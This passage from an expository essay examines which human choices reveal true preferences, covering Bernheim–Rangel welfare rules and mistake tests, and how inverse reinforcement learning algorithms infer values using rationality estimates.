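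They also ask the reader to imagine SuperReasoner, a man with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control who is otherwise exactly like Joe, whose lunch depends on which dishes the cafeteria displays most prominently. The position of the cream cake might still affect SuperReasoner's choice, because a prominent cake makes him think more about how it will taste, and intelligence alone does not determine how much taste should matter relative to health.

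If they are right, the reliability claim has a more serious problem than the evidence on mistakes suggests. If a person's preferences change with the time of day and the way options are displayed, and she has no underlying correct preferences, there is no single R from which to calculate her regret.

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argued that anyone who knows this can tell that Joe would prefer fruit to cake if he reasoned well. Infante and colleagues answer that Joe also cares about small pleasures and being spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking Joe which of these moments represents his true self doesn't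 help, because his answer may also depend on when he is asked.

Joe's regret in front of a mirror can't settle the matter alone, but Hausman's example is stronger if he regrets the cake in nearly every setting and hardly ever regrets the fruit. An observer then has a reason to favour the fruit without assuming a hidden agent. Somebody must still decide which settings to count, though.

A defender could also drop the inner agent and define a person's purified preferences as those she would have if they were consistent with one another. But there is rarely only one way to make preferences consistent. Someone who prefers a sure $3,000 to a likely $4,000, but switches when both probabilities are divided by four, could satisfy expected utility theory by changing either choice, and the theory doesn't favour one correction over the other. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are uncontroversial,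 such as households that buy the same energy from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing. Price ranks those options independently of the buyer's judgement, but no such ranking exists for an apple and a Mars bar.

### Bernheim's defence of choice

The economist Douglas Bernheim accepts much of the case against true preferences but still wants to judge people's welfare by their choices. In a 2016 paper, he calls true preferences "fictions" and finds the constructed view the most plausible. He describes being worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He adds up these feelings only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights he gives them can vary with the circumstances.

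Bernheim defers to people's choices because their lives are their own and only they experience their own feelings. But he limits this deference by distinguishing direct judgements, about what a person wants for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get it. For example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she misremembers it as holding bananas, when it holds pears and the red box holds apples. Her direct judgement about fruit is sound, but her indirect judgement about the boxes is wrong. Bernheim says behavioural economists have exposed many bad indirect judgements but no bad direct ones.

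Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that many choices belong in the direct category. People want apples for the taste or the health benefits, and hardly ever as an end in themselves, so even choosing between apples and pears involves a prediction. This fits the earlier evidence on familiarity, because a regular tea drinker can predict what tea will be like far better than a first-time buyer can judge a pension.

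When trustworthy choices disagree, Bernheim uses them to set bounds on value instead of trying to reconcile them. If someone would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, he concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. This rule, from a framework he built with Antonio Rangel, does not require her to have a single true price.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, had already described a drawback of defining welfare by choice. He considers a man who always splits a cash prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. The man might be happiest if somebody else gave him the whole prize. None of his choices can reveal this, because if he chooses to let someone else impose the unequal split, he is still responsible for it and still feels guilty. A machine that divides the money for him needs to know this, but it could watch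 him make thousands of easy choices without finding out.

### How stable are everyday preferences?

People often seem to know what they like. When someone chooses chocolate over vanilla, or salmon over tuna, Sunstein thinks an outsider is unlikely to know better. He therefore favours respecting informed, unbiased choices by default, though strong evidence of harm can override this.

Some results from experiments cited against stable preferences also support them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles had nearly equal average values, so people had little reason to favour either one. In the study by Ariely and colleagues, social security numbers changed prices but almost never made anyone prefer the trackball to the keyboard. In the high-stakes noise experiment, a random number changed participants' prices but had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing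 a bus or buying spoiled milk.

Rankings across different kinds of experience are not always reliable, though. In another experiment, 59 people in Berkeley first considered whether they would listen to the noise, for either one or three minutes, instead of drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. When they later made real choices, those who had considered one minute would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had considered three. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers suggest that people may sometimes not know whether even a familiar experience is pleasant.

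Outside the laboratory, some preferences last for decades. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans who had moved to places where different brands of packaged goods were popular. Long after moving, many still favoured the brands of the places they had left. These preferences were stable, but they depended on where people happened to have lived, so a stable preference can still have an accidental origin.

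Evidence about risk is less favourable to the trusted-choice proposal. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Bagaïni and colleagues, 2025) pooled repeated measurements from about 579,000 people. People's reports of their own risk taking were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tasks, and different measures agreed poorly with one another. An observer who wants to know how much risk a woman would accept in her pension may do better to ask her than to watch her choose between small gambles.

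### Reasons behind a preference

Even a stable preference may not contain enough information to show what someone values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a thin concept because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. A man who always buys free-range eggs may think they taste better, or he may care about hens. He would buy the same eggs in either case, but only concern for hens would give him a reason to object to his pension being invested in battery farms.

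They propose a three-step model of decisions. A person first judges the options separately by each value that matters to her, such as health, beauty or honesty. She then weighs these judgements against one another and acts on the result. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither better, but may not find them equal either. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives every outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared.

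Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning reward functions suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Easy choices often meet this condition because the weighing is trivial or the person did it long ago, but hard choices need a weighing that the person may never have attempted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour models that give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which would count against many of the quick choices that the proposal trusts most.

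Even if preferences are partly constructed, easy choices still reveal something about people's values. Most people will prefer a sandwich to a knife in the stomach however the question is asked, which rules out the hypotheses that they perfectly minimise their own values or have none. Easy choices also support rankings that stay the same across questions, times of day and displays. Where rankings change, easy choices support only a range of values. In the mug experiments by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, the median price was $7.12 among people who already had a mug to sell and $3.12 among people who could choose between a mug and cash. If one woman would give both answers, depending on the question, a machine could safely buy her a mug for $2 or sell hers for $9, but it couldn't tell from her choices whether to do either at $5.

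Her range for a pension is probably wider, because she has rarely had to decide how much income she would give up for safety. If the machine narrows it by asking whether she would give up $50 a month for a guaranteed income, she may work out the rest from that $50.

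## How to decide which choices to trust

People make simple, familiar and low-stakes decisions well in some experiments and badly in others, so an observer can't trust all of them. She needs a way to tell a person's reliable choices from the rest. She can't check whether he chose what he really wanted, because she is relying on his reliable choices to learn what he wants. Bernheim warns that economists easily fall into this circular reasoning. They identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and they infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

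An example in Bernheim and Taubinsky's *Behavioral Public Economics* (2018) shows why this circular reasoning is hard to notice from inside. Before lunchtime, Norma wants salad because it is healthier, but at lunchtime she wants pizza. One observer trusts decisions made in advance. He concludes that Norma values salad more, that the pizza was a mistake, and therefore that people choose badly when food is in front of them. Another observer trusts decisions made on the spot and concludes that the salad plan was the mistake. Each calculates that Norma's regret is zero for the decisions he trusts and positive for the others, so each thinks he trusted the right ones. Observing more of her lunch choices would not show which of them is right.

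A mathematical model of her behaviour would not settle it either. In a popular model of impatience, a person counts today's enjoyment in full but multiplies all later enjoyment by a factor β below 1 (this β is not the rationality coefficient). Suppose pizza gives Norma 10 units of pleasure at lunch, salad gives her 6 at lunch and 6 more in later health, and her β is one half. In the morning, all the enjoyment is in the future, so she values pizza at 5 and salad at 6, and prefers salad. At lunchtime, she values pizza at 10 and salad at 6 + 3 = 9, so she switches to pizza.

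Many economists call β a bias and conclude that the morning plan was right. Bernheim objects that the same equation, with the same predictions about lunch, also describes someone who is right to live in the moment and who overthinks her plans. He wonders whether economists who take the long view are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them.

### A rule for choices that conflict

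Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge people's welfare from their choices without claiming to know their true preferences. They describe a choice situation by the available options and the frame, meaning features of how the choice is made, such as the time of day or the order of a list. A frame may influence what a person picks, but someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore it.

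The observer first decides which choice situations she will take guidance from. Bernheim and Rangel call this set the welfare-relevant domain, which plays the same role as the trusted domain, D. She then ranks x above y if the person never chooses y in any trusted situation where x is also available. If he sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when he could have either, she leaves the pair unranked.

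The rankings can't be circular if the domain includes a choice from every finite set of options and the person always picks something. Suppose a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a, and he is offered all three. He can't pick b because a is there, c because b is there, or a because c is there. He would have to pick nothing, which contradicts the assumption.

The rule also never overrules a trusted choice. If he picks x in a trusted situation, no other option he had there can beat x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs does. Because the rule defers to trusted choices, it can't detect mistakes among them, so those mistakes have to be found in the first step.

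A small example shows how much depends on that step. A man chooses among fruit, nuts and cake. Just after lunch, he likes fruit best, then nuts, then cake. Late in the afternoon, when he is hungry, he prefers nuts, then cake, then fruit. Sometimes at that hour he uses a vending machine on which somebody has swapped the labels for nuts and cake, so he ends up taking cake over nuts and nuts over fruit.

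| Situations the observer trusts | Rankings that follow |
|---|---|
| All three | None |
| After lunch, and late afternoon with correct labels | Nuts beat cake |
| After lunch only | Fruit beats nuts, nuts beat cake, fruit beats cake |
| Late afternoon with correct labels only | Nuts beat cake, cake beats fruit, nuts beat fruit |

Removing situations can only add rankings, because a man who never chooses cake over nuts in two situations also never does so in one of them. An observer who discards more evidence therefore gets more definite answers. A full set of rankings is not evidence that the observer trusted the right choices, since the rankings in the last two rows are both complete and free of contradiction, but fruit is his best snack in one and his worst in the other.

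### Grounds for removing choices

Bernheim and Rangel consider several reasons an observer might give for disregarding the choices a person makes in a particular situation. One is evidence that the person didn't take in the information properly. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears the options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If the observer learns that the room was dark, or that the man is blind, she has good reason to trust the choice he made when he heard the full description. She can conclude this without knowing whether he likes x or y.

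Another reason to trust a choice would be its simplicity, on the ground that people understand simple decisions better. But Bernheim and Rangel show that trusting only choices between two options, the simplest kind, can produce contradictions. Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. If an observer trusts only these three choices, every drink is worse than another. If the observer also trusts the woman's choice of tea when all three drinks are on offer, the circle disappears. Tea now beats coffee, coffee beats juice, and the rule doesn't rank tea against juice. In this case the observer gets a usable answer only by adding a more complicated choice.

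An observer could also follow whatever the person does most often and ignore the exceptions, much as someone who trusts familiar choices does. Bernheim and Rangel object that the count depends on how the observer divides up the situations, since she can describe one kind of occasion as one situation or as fifty. They add that the person may choose best in an unusual situation, for instance if he understands his options only when someone presents them in a rare but clear way.

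A third possible criterion is coherence, which means keeping a large group of choices that agree with one another and dropping the few that don't fit. It is hard to decide how large the group must be, because any single choice is coherent on its own.

Finally, the observer could ask the person which of his choices to trust, but his answer, like Joe's about which moment showed his true self, may depend on when she asks. Bernheim and Taubinsky add that asking can introduce new errors. Suppose Norma can take a test of 100 questions in either history or biology and will earn $1 for each correct answer. She would get 80 right in history and 85 in biology, so switching to biology is worth $5 to her. But she believes she would get 70 and 95, so she will pay up to $25 to switch. She can make this mistake even if she reads every question on both tests correctly.

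### Dropping choices made under a misunderstanding

Bernheim later turned the dark-room idea into a definition of a mistake. A choice is a mistake if the person's understanding of the options or their consequences conflicts with information he already has, and he would choose a different one of those options if he understood the situation.

Bernheim illustrates this with American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic coming from the right. Nearly everybody would call this a mistake, but he wants a reason that doesn't assume we know what the pedestrian wants. The evidence is that the visitor looked only left, that he says he thought the road was clear, and that people often cross streets out of habit. When the visitor looks both ways, he waits. Together, these facts meet both conditions.

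Regret alone doesn't show that a choice rested on a misunderstanding. Suppose that Norma, in Bernheim's example of the fruit boxes, finds pears in the yellow box and wishes she had taken the red one. She may have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten the yellow box held pears and would otherwise have taken the red one, she identifies a false belief and connects it to her choice. An observer can also test for misunderstanding beforehand by asking her what she thinks is in each box.

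The test excludes the man's choice at the vending machine with swapped labels and keeps his choices in the other two situations, where he knows what he is getting. The observer can conclude from these that nuts are better for him than cake, but nothing about fruit. The same reasoning supports leaving out people's valuations of a compounded investment if they fail a quiz on compound interest, while keeping their valuations of a plainly stated sum. The test would keep both answers to the question about the disease that threatens 600 people if the respondents understood that 200 saved means 400 dead.

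The test also changes the trusted domain to include hard decisions that the person understands and exclude easy ones that he misunderstands. Simplicity, familiarity and low stakes become clues to whether he understood, which the observer can check against direct evidence.

Some choices that look like errors still pass the test. Bernheim and Taubinsky list four objections an outsider might raise to someone's choice: the person may be wrong about which options he has, be wrong about what they lead to, fail to pick the best one by his own standards, or have bad standards. They count the first two as mistakes. They are wary of the third, because an outsider can seldom support it without already knowing what the person wants, and they refuse to overrule anyone's standards. Norma understands pizza and salad, so both of her choices still count.

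Bernheim and Rangel use neuroscience to argue that some of a smoker's choices should not be trusted, even if he knows what cigarettes will do to him. The brain's dopamine system tracks which cues predict rewards, and addictive substances make it malfunction so that it exaggerates the connection. They conclude that choices an addict makes around those cues involve badly processed information, and that an observer should rely on choices he makes elsewhere, such as a commitment in advance. Bernheim stresses that this evidence is specific to addiction and does not justify favoring people's earlier plans whenever they change their minds.

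Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect minimiser, who always picks what he values least, is a harder case. He may understand his options fully, and he never chooses otherwise, so he fails to meet Bernheim's second condition and none of his choices count as mistakes. Bernheim answers that if a person really has certain values, we must be able to imagine some situation in which he would act on them. Otherwise, the theorist has merely invented those values. This principle is sensible and rules out the minimiser, but it is an assumption about what counts as a value, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to add.

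The same principle causes trouble when a misunderstanding never goes away. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, point to a case that other economists had raised against the Bernheim–Rangel rule. A person may prefer one of two options but, every time both are available, notice only the other and choose it. The rule then ranks the option he noticed above the one he prefers. Evidence about attention, such as a record of his eye movements, could show that he overlooked an option, but not what he would have chosen if he had noticed it.

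When two well-understood choices conflict, as Norma's do, Naik and Reck suggest treating the frames rather like different people whose interests a government must balance. They assume that the choices in one frame reveal what the person should have, but that the observer doesn't know which frame it is. The observer gives each frame a weight. Suppose Norma's morning choices put salad 70 cents ahead of pizza, and her lunchtime choices put pizza 45 cents ahead of salad. Salad is then better on average if the morning gets more than about 39% of the weight. Nothing in Norma's behaviour determines the weights, and the calculation assumes that a cent measures the same amount of welfare in the morning as at lunchtime. Naik and Reck do not claim to have solved this problem of comparison, which also arises between people.

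### Testing for consistency

An observer could avoid judging individual choices by checking whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. If no single set of values could explain all of them, at least one must be a mistake, assuming the person has stable values. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, proposed consistency as a general measure of how well people decide.

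According to a 2013 draft by Choi and colleagues, 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households each made 25 decisions online. Each time, they divided money between two accounts by clicking a point on a line. The computer would pay out only one of the accounts, with equal odds, so putting everything in one account was a gamble and balancing them was safe. The slope of the line set the rate for trading money in one account for money in the other, and it changed from one decision to the next.

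Suppose a participant can put at most 100 points in the first account or 50 in the second, or any mixture on the line between those limits. She chooses 20 in the first and 40 in the second. On a later screen the limits are reversed, to 50 and 100, and she chooses 40 and 20. On each screen, the combination she picked on the other would have used only 80% of her budget, so she could have had it with points to spare. No set of values on which more money is better can explain both choices. The researchers score consistency by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove all such conflicts. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and these two decisions give her a score of 0.8.

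High earners, educated people and the young were more consistent. Among people with similar incomes, education and households, those with a consistency score one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. The link barely changed when the researchers controlled for other characteristics that might explain it, so the score probably reflects a skill that is useful outside the experiment.

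But a person can be consistently wrong. Imagine a participant who always puts everything in the second account because she misread the instructions and thinks only that account pays. Her score is a perfect 1, since somebody who valued only points in that account would do the same. When the limits are 100 and 50, she takes an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. Bernheim and Taubinsky give a similar example of a man who likes oranges best, then bananas, then apples, but always mistakes apples for oranges. He takes apples over bananas every time and never contradicts himself.

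Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose consistently by adopting a simple rule to cope with a complicated task, and that these choices may not reveal their real preferences. From a low consistency score, an observer can tell that something went wrong, but not which of the 25 decisions to discard.

### Tasks with a known goal

In some activities, the observer doesn't have to infer the goal. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied human error in one of them, chess, in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. Computers have completely solved some chess positions, and a table lists the result of perfect play from each. Researchers can use the table to tell whether a move threw away a win or a draw, even in positions that challenge the world's best players.

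The researchers used several million recorded games to compare how well the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position predicted errors. Difficulty was a much better predictor than skill or time. This is the most direct support so far for trusting simple decisions, because what counts as an error does not depend on the players' own choices. The result also suggests that an observer should consider the decision before considering who is making it.

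Chess has another advantage for the noisy-choice model. An observer can estimate only the product βd from ordinary choices, but in a solved chess position she knows d, the difference in value between the moves, so she can estimate β separately and see how it falls as positions get harder. To apply those estimates to someone choosing a pension, she would have to assume that people make similar errors in pension choices and chess positions of similar difficulty. She would also have to judge how hard the pension choice is without knowing the right answer.

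The goal we assume may not be the one a particular player has. A father who lets his daughter win a game makes many moves that would be terrible if he were trying to win, but they serve his actual goal.

Choices with a dominated option work the same way, except that the goal is more money instead of checkmate. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite a large American firm where most employees chose dominated health plans. Many of these plans had a lower deductible, the amount a patient pays before insurance starts, but their extra premiums cost more than the lower deductible could save. Somebody who pays $600 a year more to cut a deductible by $500 loses at least $100 whether or not she falls ill.

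These errors are nearly undeniable, but Bernheim and Taubinsky doubt that an observer can learn much from them about other decisions. Picking the undominated plan is a mathematical problem with one right answer. When the answer depends on taste, people may be slower to notice that arithmetic still matters, or may reason their way to what they already wanted. Error rates could therefore be higher in those decisions than in problems with one right answer.

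### Borrowing other people's choices

An observer can also rely on the choices of people who chose in better conditions. *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) found that shoppers buy less when price labels include sales tax than when the tax appears only at the till. Since the purchase is the same either way, the paper treats choices made with the tax in plain view as the better guide to what shoppers want.

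Bernheim thinks the approach is legitimate but the evidence is incomplete. The researchers' exit survey showed that most shoppers knew about the tax. They may have forgotten it while choosing, in which case the label showing the tax corrected a mistake. Or the label may have changed how they felt about the purchase by reminding them that they were giving money to the government, which they dislike. To tell these apart, researchers would need to show that shoppers who see ordinary labels aren't thinking about the tax when they put something in the basket.

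Allcott and Taubinsky, in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015), applied a similar idea to light bulbs. They measured how much people would pay for an energy-saving bulb, gave them information about its running costs, and measured again. Because this compares each person before and after, the observer doesn't have to assume that two groups share the same tastes, but still has to assume that the information corrected people's beliefs without also making them feel they ought to buy the greener bulb.

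When an observer can't inform the people she is studying, she might look at the choices of people who are already informed. Doctors' medical choices, or financial professionals' investments, could show what everyone would choose if they understood the options. This works if experts differ from everyone else only in knowledge. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that experts may also want different things, and that expertise can bring errors of its own, as when medical training makes people worry too much about their health.

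Goldin and Reck, in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), start instead with people whose choices don't depend on the frame. Suppose that 50% of a firm's employees join its pension plan when they have to sign up, and 90% do when the firm enrols them automatically but lets them leave. If nobody would go against the default under both systems, 50% would join either way, 10% would stay out either way, and 40% would follow the default. Of the 60% who choose consistently, five in six want the pension.

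The preferences of the remaining 40% are unknown. If they are like the consistent choosers, about 83% of all employees want the pension. If none of them wants it, the figure is 50%, and if all of them do, it is 90%. Employees may accept the default because they hardly care or because they have less money to spare, and either reason would make them different from the consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck therefore study how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. An observer could, for instance, compare the choices of consistent choosers of different ages and incomes, then adjust for the ages and incomes of those who follow the default. This accounts only for differences she can measure.

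Consistent choosers can also be mistaken, because their consistency shows only that one feature of the decision doesn't sway them. An employee who believes the plan is free money, when it comes out of his wages, will join under either arrangement.

### Where the judgement about values goes

Bernheim's misunderstanding test breaks the circle, because an observer can find out whether somebody knows what is in a box without knowing which fruit they like. Solved chess positions and dominated options also break it, but they require a goal fixed in advance. Consistency scores don't address what people want, so they can't identify the choices that reveal it. The other methods still require somebody to make a judgement about values. Under the Bernheim–Rangel rule, that judgement lies in the choice of domain, under Naik and Reck's proposal in the weights, and in the studies of experts and consistent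 choosers in the assumption that different people want the same things.

Even the misunderstanding test requires researchers to decide what people care about. If a man cares only about what he eats, then picking fruit at one o'clock and cake at four is inconsistent. It is consistent if he also cares about eating what he felt like when he ordered. An observer could keep adding concerns like this until he counts as a perfect maximiser whatever he chooses. Bernheim and Taubinsky conclude that choices alone can't show where to stop adding concerns, and that researchers need other evidence, such as what people say matters to them.

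In the pension example, the observer therefore has to do more than watch. The observer can ask the woman what she thinks each plan will pay, correct any mistakes, and see whether she changes her mind. If she then picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical plans, that is good evidence that she dislikes paying fees. Suppose instead that she would give up $50 a month for a guaranteed income when the question mentions safety, but only $20 when it mentions cost. If she understands the plans both times, this test gives the observer no reason to discard either answer.

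## Algorithms that learn from reliable choices and apply the result elsewhere

Once an observer has decided which choices to trust, she has to infer values from them that she can use in harder cases. Most algorithms that do this express trust as a number, the rationality coefficient β, rather than sorting choices into trusted and untrusted ones. If β is wrong, the inferred values will be wrong too.

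### From choices to values

The noisy-choice formula also works in reverse. An observer who has counted how often a person picks one of two options, a share p of the time, can solve for the difference in value, d:

d = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

Suppose a woman picks one of two options 73% of the time. The difference in value between them is 1 if β is 1, and 0.25 if β is 4. So an observer who measures β as 4 on her easy choices and then uses it for her pension choices, where β is 1, will estimate the difference in value between the pension options at a quarter of its true size.

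This does damage when the observer combines values from settings where the woman is not equally reliable. If it shrank all her values by the same factor, it would be harmless, because her ranking of outcomes would stay the same. Suppose β is 4 when she compares fees, which is easy, and 1 when she compares guarantees, which is hard. In 73% of her choices about fees, she picks the plan that saves her $10 a month, and she picks a plan with a guaranteed income just as often when comparing guarantees. An observer who uses one β for both concludes that the guarantee is worth $10 a month to her. It is actually worth four times as much, or about $40 if each dollar matters equally. A machine using the $10 figure would give up her guarantee to save $20 a month, leaving her worse off.

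*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives an upper limit on the loss from a wrong β. The limit grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 900 times higher for a person who is four times as reliable as the observer assumes than for one who is 10% more reliable than assumed.

### Measuring reliability with a known goal

To measure β, an observer needs choices for which she already knows d, as in solved chess positions. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) get such choices by giving a person a list of what each colour is worth and having them move around a grid of coloured squares. They then find the β that makes the person's behaviour most likely, given those values, and use it later when they don't know a person's goal.

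They measure β separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a route, comparing two finished routes, and stopping a robot partway along its route. In simulations, estimating β from 20 pieces of feedback given for known goals worked about as well as knowing the true β. The usual practice of setting β to 1 for all feedback did much worse when people were less reliable than β = 1 implies.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose an observer thinks a woman is equally likely to value A above B by 1 or B above A by 1. She prefers A, but she slips once and picks B. The observer's odds in favour of the wrong answer are now exp(β) to 1, which is about 3 to 1 if the observer assumes a β of 1, 55 to 1 for a β of 4, and 22,000 to 1 for a β of 10. Calling a domain trusted amounts to assigning it a very high β, so a single slip inside it can mislead the observer more than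 many slips elsewhere. If the observer assumes too low a β for somebody who never slips, each choice is still evidence for the right answer, and the observer only needs to see more of them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a different algorithm on simulated demonstrators, from random to perfect, and also finds that slightly underestimating their rationality is better than overestimating it.

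The advice to err on the low side has a limit. When Ghosal and colleagues assumed too low a β, a machine that pursued the inferred rewards still behaved about as well, but the rewards themselves were less accurate. They attribute this to the fact that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. An observer who only wants the machine to move around similar grids can ignore the inaccuracy, but it matters to one who plans to weigh the rewards against values learned elsewhere, as in the pension example.

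Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were short-sighted, fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, or too optimistic about good outcomes. Each method was scored by regret, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than moving at random. For someone with the first two biases together, setting β to 1 gave a regret of 0.37, measuring β gave 0.11, and knowing the exact biases gave 0.05. Measuring β did not help with optimism, because the best-fitting β changed with the goal and a β measured on one goal was wrong for the next. With some extreme biases, every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally well. In one case of extreme short-sightedness, β was stable across goals and the model fitted closely, yet the inferred rewards were worse than those inferred by an observer who knew the bias. A stable β and a good fit are therefore not enough to show that choices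 in a domain can be trusted.

The study also tested seven real people. Demonstrating a route was hard because the marker slid around and moved six squares a second whether or not the person was ready. Comparing two finished routes was easy because people could take as long as they liked and saw how much time each route spent on each colour. Measuring β made no reliable difference in the comparisons, where participants were close to perfect, but it clearly improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, where they made more mistakes. The study is tiny, but it compares the same people pursuing the same goals in an easier and a harder task, and they were more reliable in the easier one.

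In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were highly reliable, because a demonstration is a choice among a great many routes. When people were unreliable, comparisons were more informative, because the machine can pick two routes it will learn something from comparing, while an unreliable demonstrator often takes a route from which it learns little. A machine that can choose its questions could therefore look for easy ones instead of waiting for the person to make an easy choice.

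All of this depends on people adopting a goal because a researcher gave it to them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in many settings. In an interview about learning human biases, Daniel Filan mentioned that experimental economists avoid some of the difficulty by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning as one, so they should be exactly twice as valuable, whatever the prize is worth to the person. But this assumes that people take probabilities at face value, and in many experiments they don't.

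### Learning how a person plans

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner instead of a single number. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map of a small world and a reward function, and outputs what the person would do there. They then looked for reward functions that made the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

The first assumption is that a person plans the same way in similar environments. Shah told Filan that he could not write down a formal definition of "the same", because one planner could contain the rule "do this in the first world and something unrelated in the second". In practice, the researchers used one network for every world and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns.

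Because this alone doesn't rule out a perfect minimiser, the researchers added one of two further assumptions, each with its own procedure.

An observer who knows what the person wants in some worlds can start with those. Shah and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the behaviour in 7,000 worlds with known rewards. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other worlds until it reproduced the behaviour there too.

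If the observer knows no rewards, she can assume that the person is close to optimal. Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated worlds, then used it to make a first guess at the rewards from the person's behaviour. Next they adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the behaviour. Because the network starts near perfect planning, small adjustments can add biases but are unlikely to make it minimise reward.

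Shah and colleagues tested both procedures on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly. Two overvalued the present, and only one of these foresaw temptation. One looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The averages for the two groups of six are calculated from the individual scores they report.

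| What the algorithm assumes or learns about the planner | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Learns it from worlds with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learns it from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Learns it with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

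Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either perfect planning or noisy rationality. Without the near-optimal start, it did about as well as a machine pursuing random rewards. The learned planner and rewards together still reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were meaningless on their own, as one would expect from the theorem that any behaviour fits any values.

The method with no near-optimal start also predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the method with the near-optimal start. It was the best predictor for the other eleven simulated people too. Anyone choosing between these methods by how well they predicted a person's next move would have picked the one whose inferred values were worthless.

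Another reason the benefits of learning the planner were modest is that the neural network only approximates planning, which reduced the reward the observer recovered. When learning from the perfect demonstrator, the observer recovered 98.1% of the reward with an exact planner, but only about 87% with either learning method. For each of the five biased people without noise, an exact planner that ignored the bias did better than any method that learned it. But the same planner recovered only 8.7% on the noisy version of the perfect demonstrator, so it isn't a safe choice either. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

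The biases in this test may have done unusually little harm, because even a biased demonstrator often ended up at the best square, and knowing where that square is was enough for a near-perfect score. The researchers did not test real people. They also call their first assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone may use different rules of thumb to choose a supermarket queue and a mortgage.

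That warning matters a great deal for the proposal to trust easy choices. Shah and colleagues keep the planner fixed and let the rewards change from one world to the next, whereas the proposal keeps the rewards fixed and lets the planner get worse as decisions get harder. Either approach lets an observer apply something she learns from one set of decisions to another. If the planner and the rewards both change between choosing a tea and choosing a pension, she can't use the first choice to interpret the second.

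### Reliability that changes with the situation

Several methods let reliability vary within the set of choices they learn from, so that the observer doesn't have to draw the boundary of the trusted domain by hand. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, study a machine that learns a task by imitating several people without knowing who is good at it. One person may be better at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The machine estimates which skills each situation requires and how much of each skill each person has, and combines the two into an expertise score ρ between 0 and 1. It then models the person's chance of taking an action as

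ρ × (chance under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

A score of 1 means the person acts exactly as the best policy would, and 0 means she acts at random. With two actions and a score of 0.5, she takes the better action 75% of the time. The machine finds the policy and the scores together by looking for the combination that makes everybody's recorded behaviour most likely. In tests on simulated grids, human control of robots and chess endgames, this method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by an average of 7%. The learned policy could also outperform the best of the people it had learned from.

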